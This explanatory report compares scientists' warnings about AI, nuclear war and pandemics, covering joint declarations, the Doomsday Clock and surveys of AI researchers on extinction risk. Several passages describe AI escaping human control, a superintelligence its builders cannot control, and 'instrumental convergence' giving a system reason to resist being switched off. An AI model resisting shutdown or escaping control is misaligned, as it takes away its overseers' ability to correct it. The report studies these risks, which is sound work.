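Bengio calls AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons". AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the rivalry it creates between states. The United States and China each have reason to fear that the other will get ahead, and steps one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other, as in the nuclear arms race. Bengio finds some hope in this rivalry. He told Transformer that each country wants the others to follow rules, and that the same interest led governments to manage nuclear risks together.

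Like the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons in 1945, Hinton and Bengio helped to create the technology they now fear. But the physicists spoke after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, when nobody doubted that the weapon worked. Computer scientists are warning about a capability that they have yet to demonstrate, so their argument relies more on their standing as inventors.

The comparison with nuclear weapons starts to fail on control of materials. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium and count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted in this way. A trained model is a file, and Bengio points out that models can leak and that rivals can copy the methods. A treaty could limit the computing power used for training, which is the closest equivalent to uranium. But while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb can't shrink in the same way, programmers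 keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a safe limit might become unsafe within a few years.

Nuclear tests are also much easier to interpret. Distant instruments can record the ground shaking from an explosion, which lets scientists estimate its size. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, which makes an agreement harder to reach and a miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

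AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built the nuclear arsenals and still own them, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and sell them to the public, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A country could give up its warheads without disrupting hospitals or offices, but giving up AI would be more disruptive. This may be why the remedies that Hinton and Russell favour are modelled mostly on civilian regulation. Hinton wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would make companies show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before release, and Russell wants licences like those in aviation and medicine. Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island also concerns a civilian industry, nuclear power, where the danger is an accident that the owner has every reason to prevent.

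The largest difference is what happens to the winner of a race. A state with nuclear weapons controls them, and the threat of retaliation gives it a reason not to use them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence adds a danger that earlier arms races lacked, because the country that builds it first may be no more able to control it than anyone else. The threat of retaliation would not deter a system that has no cities to protect. This difference matters only if AI systems can pursue ends that nobody gave them, and on that point LeCun and Ng would say that even the comparison with a weapon overstates what AI can do.

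## Joint declarations and the Doomsday Clock

A joint warning records what a large group of scientists was willing to say in public. Its drafters have to leave out anything that would drive signatories away, usually starting with probabilities, so it seldom shows what each signatory believes. None of the eight texts below gives a figure for the chance of extinction.

| Text | Who signed | Worst outcome named | Ranking of the threats | Main request |
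|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 9 July 1955 | 11 people: eight physicists, a chemist, a geneticist and a philosopher | End of the human race | None, nuclear weapons only | Governments should settle disputes without war |
| Mainau Declaration, 15 July 1955 | 18 Nobel laureates in science, 52 within a year | Mankind destroys itself | None, nuclear weapons only | Nations should renounce force |
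| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | More than 350 at launch, mostly AI researchers and executives | Extinction | AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Mainau Declaration, July 2024 | 104 Nobel laureates by September | End of civilisation "as we know it" | None, nuclear weapons only | Nations should ensure that nobody uses nuclear weapons again |
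| Chicago declaration, July 2025 | Nobel laureates (129 a year later) and nuclear experts | End of civilisation | Only nuclear war could do it "in an afternoon" | Arms control talks, human control of launches |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | Over 134,000 people, many from outside science | None in the statement itself | None, AI only | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
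| Rome Declaration, 16 July 2026 | No list of names; more than 200 people attended | Nuclear annihilation | AI race "equally dangerous" | Treaty on AI in nuclear command, coordinated AI slowdown, disarmament |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | About 1,300 employees of AI companies | AI beyond human understanding or control | None, AI only | US support for tools to slow AI development |

Engineered disease is missing from this list, except as part of "pandemics" in the 2023 sentence. In joint warnings, such as those about splicing DNA in 1974 and mirror bacteria in 2024, biologists have asked colleagues to stop particular experiments but not compared the dangers of their field with those of others.

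### What the signatories feared

The oldest and starkest claim about nuclear weapons comes from *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), preserved by Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament group that grew out of it. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others reported that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They counted the loss of great cities among the "minor disasters" of such a war, because they thought the world might recover within a few centuries even if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died.

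The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto based its warning of extinction on radioactive dust. The Castle Bravo test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat the year before, and nobody knew how far the dust from many such bombs might travel. The manifesto admitted that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It gave no names or figures to support this, so readers cannot check it. Its extinction claim is the plainest in any of the nuclear texts, but it depends on fallout, and researchers now worry more about soot.

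Russell and Einstein's group thought that banning the bomb would not be enough, because both sides would start making bombs again as soon as war broke out. They asked governments to give up world war as a means to any end. The eleven signatories did not agree on every phrase. The geneticist Hermann Muller added a note insisting that any disarmament be balanced, and the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added two of his own.

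Six days later, 18 Nobel laureates issued the first Mainau Declaration. Its drafters were Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission, and Max Born, who had signed the manifesto. According to the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*, the laureates saw "with horror" that science was giving mankind the means to destroy itself. *This Day in History*, a calendar of environmental history, quotes their concession that fear of the bomb might be preserving peace for now. But they thought governments were deluding themselves if they expected that to last.

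The laureates who revived the declaration in 2024 came from more fields. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists 34 winners of the chemistry prize, 33 of the physics prize and 25 of the prize in physiology or medicine, along with eight economists, three peace laureates and a writer. They warned of a "significant probability" that someone would use nuclear weapons. They also wrote that the number of countries with nuclear weapons had risen ten-fold since 1955, but it rose from three to nine. Evidently none of the 104 signatories corrected this error, so their signatures are weak evidence that every statement in the declaration is accurate.

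The AI statements have become milder about the outcome and more specific about the remedy. In 2023 the signatories named extinction and asked only that reducing the risk become a priority. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The 2025 statement does not mention a specific disaster. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the organisers' list of concerns, which range from lost jobs and freedoms to possible human extinction, and a person could sign because of any of them.

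SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced models signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The employees did not mention extinction, but wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it.

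The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) reprints their explanation that no company or country can easily slow down alone while its rivals carry on. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, calls the request vague. The signatories know more than outsiders about their companies' unreleased systems. They also have to keep working at those companies, which may be one reason for the cautious wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

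### Why "alongside" does not mean "as likely as"

People often quote the 2023 sentence as if it ranked AI level with nuclear war. The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The organisers' press release that day, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), had a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote that the signatories considered it "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, a page campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, later presented the claim that the two risks are on a par as the experts' own statement.

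They signed something weaker. How much priority a danger deserves depends on its probability, but also on how bad the outcome would be and on how much good an extra effort would do:

value of an effort = chance of the disaster × harm if it happens × share of the risk that the effort removes

In a hypothetical example, two dangers would each kill everyone. The first has a 10% chance of happening, and a billion dollars would remove a thousandth of that risk. The second has a 0.1% chance, and the same money would remove a tenth of it. In both cases, the money lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 of a percentage point, so the two dangers deserve equal priority for the next billion dollars, although the first is a hundred times as likely.

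The sentence also compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear wars, most of which humanity would survive. Someone who thinks nuclear war is fifty times as likely as extinction from AI could sign without hesitation, because extinction would be so much worse.

The Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), says that the nuclear arms race is getting worse and that "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race". It is the only one of the eight texts that calls two of the dangers equal, but it compares races between states and does not say how likely either race is to end in disaster.

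Most of the reasons they gave were about AI making nuclear war more likely, by leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, helping hackers attack vital systems, and spreading false information that makes it harder for governments to trust each other. They also expected job losses to sharpen economic rivalry between nuclear-armed countries. They came close to the fears of Hinton and Bengio in only one passage, where they wrote that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor the process and stop it.

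Clarke reports that the organisers had put the "equally dangerous" sentence into the preparatory materials for the meeting. More than 200 people were willing to adopt it, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their support is some evidence of how far opinion has moved, but it doesn't show that 200 people reached the same ranking independently.

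A year earlier, many of the same organisers had treated nuclear war as a unique threat. In the declaration reproduced in Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), laureates and nuclear experts meeting in Chicago wrote that "there is only one challenge that could end civilization in an afternoon". They called the risks of AI unprecedented, but their specific requests were to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and to involve at least two people in any decision to use one.

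W. E. Moerner, a chemist who signed the 2024 Mainau Declaration, was still talking about AI this way in July 2026. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), he described simulated war games in which AI systems almost always escalated towards nuclear weapons, and asked who would be accountable for a machine's mistake.

The Chicago and Rome texts do not strictly contradict each other. Nuclear war could well be the fastest way to end civilisation even if an AI race is as dangerous over several decades. The guest lists probably also explain much of the change, since Chicago was a meeting about nuclear war and the organisers in Rome invited people who build AI.

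### Whether the same people sign both kinds of text

The lists of scientists who signed warnings about nuclear war and about AI overlap only slightly. A larger overlap would suggest that scientists who compare the two threats still fear both. None of the 50 leading signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is among the 104 laureates who signed Mainau 2024. John Mather, who shared the 2006 physics prize, is the only Mainau signatory among the five Nobel laureates whom the Future of Life Institute announced as supporters of its superintelligence statement.

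Much of this gap comes from who was eligible. Only Nobel laureates could sign the Mainau text, and there is no Nobel Prize for computer science. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both signed the 2023 sentence, won theirs in October 2024, a few weeks after the count of 104. So did the economist Daron Acemoglu, another of the five. Frank Wilczek was already eligible, having shared the 2004 physics prize with David Gross, who helped to start the 2024 Mainau Declaration. Wilczek signed the superintelligence statement, but his name isn't among the 104. He may have disagreed with the declaration, or perhaps nobody reached him in time.

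Specialists in nuclear danger signed the AI texts. The 2023 list includes Alan Robock, who has modelled nuclear winter for decades, Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written for many years about the risk of nuclear war. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, signed the superintelligence statement, as did Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy official under President Obama. These people know what the comparison with nuclear war implies and did not find it absurd. Robock's signature is stronger evidence that the comparison is reasonable than that of an AI executive, who may never have studied nuclear war. None of these specialists said which danger they thought was greater.

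Jack Szostak, who helped bring together the scientists behind the mirror-bacteria warning, also signed the 2024 Mainau Declaration on nuclear weapons.

The overlap is greater among the organisers. The Nobel Laureate Assembly, which produced the Chicago text, lists among its organisers Gross; Karen Hallberg of Pugwash; Alexandra Bell, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*; and Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the *Bulletin* board that sets the Doomsday Clock. Hallberg and Holz also spoke at the Rome meeting. Mainau, Chicago, Rome and the Clock are therefore only partly independent warnings, because the same few people were involved in several of them.

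### The objection that extinction talk distracts

Some critics think the AI warnings do harm even if the people who sign them are sincere. When the 2023 sentence appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Others worried more that the warnings draw attention away from present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on the public debate, quotes the editors of *Nature* as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors wanted people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday and discuss the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information.

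The Center for AI Safety had anticipated this criticism in its press release. It said that dealing with the harms people already feel was crucial, but argued that governments should also prepare for later dangers, since few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19. Neither side had evidence on whether attention to one concern reduces attention to the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control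 group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, although the critics' argument implied that it would fall. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

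One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

Frightening people about extinction does not seem to make them forget about bias or unemployment, so the simple version of the objection looks wrong. But the experiments measured what members of the public thought straight after reading a few headlines, and *Nature*'s editors were also worried about what governments and researchers do. Surveys of attitudes can't rule out that extinction could take up a larger share of ministers' limited time and research agencies' limited budgets, even if public concern about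 present harms stayed the same.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about work, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. Together with the Zurich experiments, their result suggests that extinction warnings affect the public less than either the people who issue them or their critics suppose.

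### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is a judgement that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has repeated since 1947, whereas most declarations record what a group thought on one day. Scientists from the wartime bomb project had founded the magazine two years earlier. For the June 1947 cover, an editor asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of them, for a design. According to Paste's *The Doomsday Clock Is Stupid*, which quotes the *Bulletin*'s history, she first considered the symbol for uranium. She settled on a clock set to seven minutes to midnight, which represents global destruction.

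For a quarter of a century, the *Bulletin*'s editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands. After his death in 1973, the board of directors took over, and since 2008 a Science and Security Board of specialists has made the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023). The specialists review the year's events, consult a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, and agree on a time.

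The Doomsday Clock was almost entirely about nuclear war until 2007 or 2008 (accounts differ), when the *Bulletin* added climate change, along with biological and cyber threats. It added AI during the following decade as one of several "disruptive technologies", and the board still puts it under that heading.

On 27 January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Nuclear weapons come first in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The board pointed to three conflicts during 2025 involving nuclear-armed states: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was also about to expire. The Bulletin's *Sliding further down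 a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) adds that nobody outside Iran knew what had become of over 400 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. The board wrote of catastrophe but did not mention human extinction.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board used its most extreme language for mirror life. *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) calls it "a potential existential risk to all life on Earth" and attributes that conclusion to the 38 scientists who published the 2024 warning. This is harsher than the passage in their technical report about the extinction of vulnerable plants and animals. Although the board ranked mirror life first for how bad it could get, it said the most urgent biological problem was "perhaps" cuts to American public health services, which could leave the country less able to cope with an ordinary epidemic.

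The board discussed AI as something that makes other dangers worse. It worried that armed forces would rely too heavily on systems nobody can inspect, especially in nuclear command, and that someone might use AI to design a pathogen that people have no defence against. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) gives more space to false information, including fake videos, which makes it harder for the public to deal with nuclear war or climate change. The main statement includes AI in a list of "apocalyptic dangers", but neither document describes an AI system escaping human control.

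This is close to the opposite of Hinton's view, perhaps because the board's members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies in general. The statement also came out six months before the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-July, Holz was telling journalists in Rome that AI is "a technology we do not understand", so the next statement may devote more space to it.

### Whether the Clock measures anything

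Steven Pinker calls the yearly announcement a publicity stunt that makes the world seem more dangerous than it is. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who used to chair the *Bulletin*'s sponsors, agrees that it is a stunt but says it worked, because people otherwise avoid thinking about nuclear weapons. Brane Space (2020), a blog that quotes both men, also reports Krauss's more serious complaint that policy now counts for more than science in setting the clock, and that "atomic scientists" have no special authority on policy. The January 2026 statement gives him some support, since it repeatedly criticises the Trump administration on energy, public health and missile defence. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) makes the same charge from the political right.

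The Clock's past settings raise more doubts about its reliability. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* points out that the Clock stood at a relatively safe seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* notes that it showed three minutes both in the mid-1980s, when there were about 60,000 nuclear weapons, and in 2015, when there were far fewer.

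The *Bulletin* calls the Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability and doesn't claim to set it by a formula. Its website compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results, considers things that are harder to measure, and then makes a diagnosis. That partly answers the point about Cuba, because the board judges lasting conditions and the crisis was over in two weeks. The *Bulletin* moved the hands back to twelve minutes to midnight in 1963 in response to the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor* (2023) defends the Clock more simply, on the grounds that it represents real dangers, whatever one thinks of the metaphor.

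A change in a vulnerability indicator should mean something, but it is hard to say what a change of four seconds means. The hands stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, twelve times as far away as in 2026. Nobody on the board has said that the danger is now twelve times as great, or explained what such a ratio would measure. The board now works in seconds because there is less room to move the hands as they get closer to midnight.

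The Clock has a worse fault as a way of comparing nuclear weapons, biology and AI, because it combines them in a single number. If the board thought the nuclear danger had fallen and the danger from mirror life had risen by the same amount, the hands would stay where they were. "Midnight" also means something different for each threat. A nuclear war could be over in a day, while mirror bacteria might take years to spread and a changing climate does its damage over generations. The written statements are far more useful than the time on the dial, since they treat each danger separately and give reasons that a reader can check.

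Unlike a doctor, who sees many patients and learns from those who get worse, the board can't find out whether its diagnoses were right. It has watched only one world for 79 years, and that world hasn't reached midnight. The board may have been right all along about a danger the world was lucky to escape, or it may have exaggerated the danger since 1947. The record is equally consistent with both.

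## Surveys of scientists

Surveys record each scientist's view separately, whereas a joint declaration gives one view for everyone who signed it. Survey results can therefore show how much scientists disagree and whether many of them share the views of their famous colleagues. However, most surveys have asked one profession about its own technology, and only a few have asked the same people about several threats.

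### Several threats, one set of people

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the participants an informal questionnaire and published the answers as *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). For each danger, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. These were the medians:

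| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
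| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Participants ranked the threats differently depending on the size of the disaster. They thought nuclear war and an engineered pandemic were equally likely to kill a billion people, and AI half as likely. But they thought AI was much more likely than either to cause human extinction.

The group feared AI because they doubted that anyone would survive an AI disaster, although they thought one less likely than a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Dividing the last column by the one before it estimates the chance that a disaster would kill everyone if it killed at least a billion people. That chance was about one in ten for nuclear war, one in five for engineered pandemics, and 100% for AI. These estimates are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

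The numbers deserve little weight. Only a small group filled in the questionnaire, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on such dangers, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, which would have lowered the medians. Respondents put nanotechnology level with AI at the top of the list, a fear typical of the period of Bill Joy's essay. Toby Ord, who worked at the same institute, later ranked AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in the same order, but he rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, compared with five times in the 2008 survey.

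Nobel laureates ranked the threats very differently. In 2017 a magazine and the organisers of the Lindau meetings asked 50 winners of the prizes in science, medicine and economics, about a fifth of those then living, what they considered the biggest threat to humanity. Times Higher Education's *Populism and polarisation ‘threaten science’, Nobel laureates say* (2017) reports that 34% named population growth or environmental damage, 23% nuclear war and 8% infectious disease or drug resistance. According to The Independent's *Donald Trump, nuclear war and climate change among gravest threats to humanity*, only two laureates named AI, fewer than named selfishness or dishonesty.

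These percentages reflect how often laureates named each threat and don't measure how likely it is. Twenty-three per cent of fifty is eleven and a half, so the base must be something other than the fifty laureates, perhaps the total number of threats named, since some laureates gave more than one. Those who chose disease were thinking mostly of drug-resistant germs, which have little to do with engineered pathogens.

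The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un were threatening each other that summer, and Times Higher Education thought this had probably increased the laureates' fear of nuclear war. ChatGPT's release was still five years away, and three quarters of the laureates did not believe that AI or robots would reduce the need for human researchers, so they had little reason to see AI as a threat to human survival.

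For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed other researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed.

Improve the News' *Survey* reports in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, which is a stronger claim than calling it plausible. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can call it plausible without fearing it. The respondents said only whether an AI catastrophe might be as bad as a nuclear war, not whether it was more likely.

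The sample also covers only 5% of the people Michael and colleagues wanted to survey: 327 of the roughly 6,300 who had written at least two papers in the field's main venues in three years. They recruited partly through Twitter and their own contacts. As a result, 58% of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 3% lived in China, compared with 9% of members.

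### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known figures on AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It tries to contact everyone who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2023 it expanded from two venues to six, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those it contacted.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

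Each respondent gets one of three versions of the question about extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, print all of them with the results for 2023. The outcome is always "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a takeover that kills nobody. The versions differ in what causes the outcome and by when:

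- The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause it. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- The loss-of-control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- The hundred-year version is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

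Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median for the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very high estimates. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. Both figures are correct, but a journalist who writes that researchers "put the risk at 18%" is reporting an average that most of them would consider too high.

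The median doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% passes half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version of the question, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions combined. A difference of a few respondents in every hundred may therefore have been enough to double the median.

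The answers to the loss-of-control version have a more serious problem. Losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and with the 2023 sample sizes, a difference in means this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine, as Steven Pinker says of vivid disasters in general.

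Everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a related question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among possible results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, little more than half of the 16.2% from the general version. Assuming such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the estimate. Perhaps people give less to the worst result when they must also assign percentages to good ones.

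Estimates of when such machines will arrive depend on wording even more. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers imply a wait of 17 years, and the second group's imply 34. A separate, similar-sounding question asked when machines could take over every occupation, rather than every task. In the 2024 survey, the estimated date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The researchers don't know why the two differ so much.

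Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the other group's. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' answers would change less, because those respondents are used to numbers and because the ones who had thought most about the risk gave the higher estimates. That is reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tried the experiment on AI researchers.

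Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction promotes the idea. The objection has some force against the exact percentages, since a respondent who has never considered extinction may answer 5% as a polite way to say "unlikely". But respondents who thought the idea absurd could answer zero.

AI Impacts' 2024 survey asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. About 70% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups using AI to get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals and 83% for false information. They therefore seem more worried that people will make pathogens with AI than that AI will pursue goals of its own. However, as Grace and colleagues said of the same question in 2023, respondents may be concerned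 about a scenario because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible, and their answers don't show which.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

The obvious worry about a 10% response rate is that people who fear AI are keener to answer a survey about it. Paul Christiano estimated what that could do in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, and looked at the roughly 40% who had given a chance of 10% or more. The correction works on odds:

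true odds = odds in the sample / how much likelier worried people are to reply

Dividing the ratio of 40 to 60 by three gives 40 to 180, or about 18% of the total (Christiano said 20%). The same assumption would cut the 51% in the 2024 survey to about 26%.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that most people who declined the 2023 survey could not have known it asked about risk, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The researchers also paid respondents and sent many reminders, so that curiosity would not be the only reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, including the questions about extinction. In a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

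AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely than others to respond. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample can't include many such people. The group also found that women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia replied somewhat less often but gave higher estimates of the danger, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate.

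The survey's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median answer was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This reply is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a few committed respondents can move a long way. If the tenth of respondents with a particular interest gave a hypothetical average of 50%, their answers would account for about 5 of the mean's 16 percentage points. The reply also doesn't account for the change from 2023 to 2024. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, and since a few people in every hundred were enough to double the median, a small difference in who replied could have caused the change.

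Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where it finds people to survey. This gap may now matter more than the previous one, since these researchers know the newest systems best. Respondents also answered a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

About 760 published AI researchers, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered, put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 10 per cent or more. Whatever the majority who did not respond think, at least some people who understand the technology take the danger seriously.

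### Other questions to AI researchers

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries one open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* calls the answers "a very different story" from the usual one. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk.

The two results are compatible, as Portfolio also notes. Someone may think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is happening now, such as false information or lost jobs. The London team learned what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts learned what people say once someone raises the subject of extinction. The London survey's larger sample does not make its figure more reliable, since AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%.

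For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and how well they knew the arguments. He found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool humans can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are divided in the same way. Seventy-eight per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off.

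The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, which he takes as a reason to explain the concepts better. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried also read about them, and those who find the subject silly don't. A survey taken once can't separate these two effects. Familiarity also doesn't always lead to worry, since LeCun certainly knows the arguments and rejects them.

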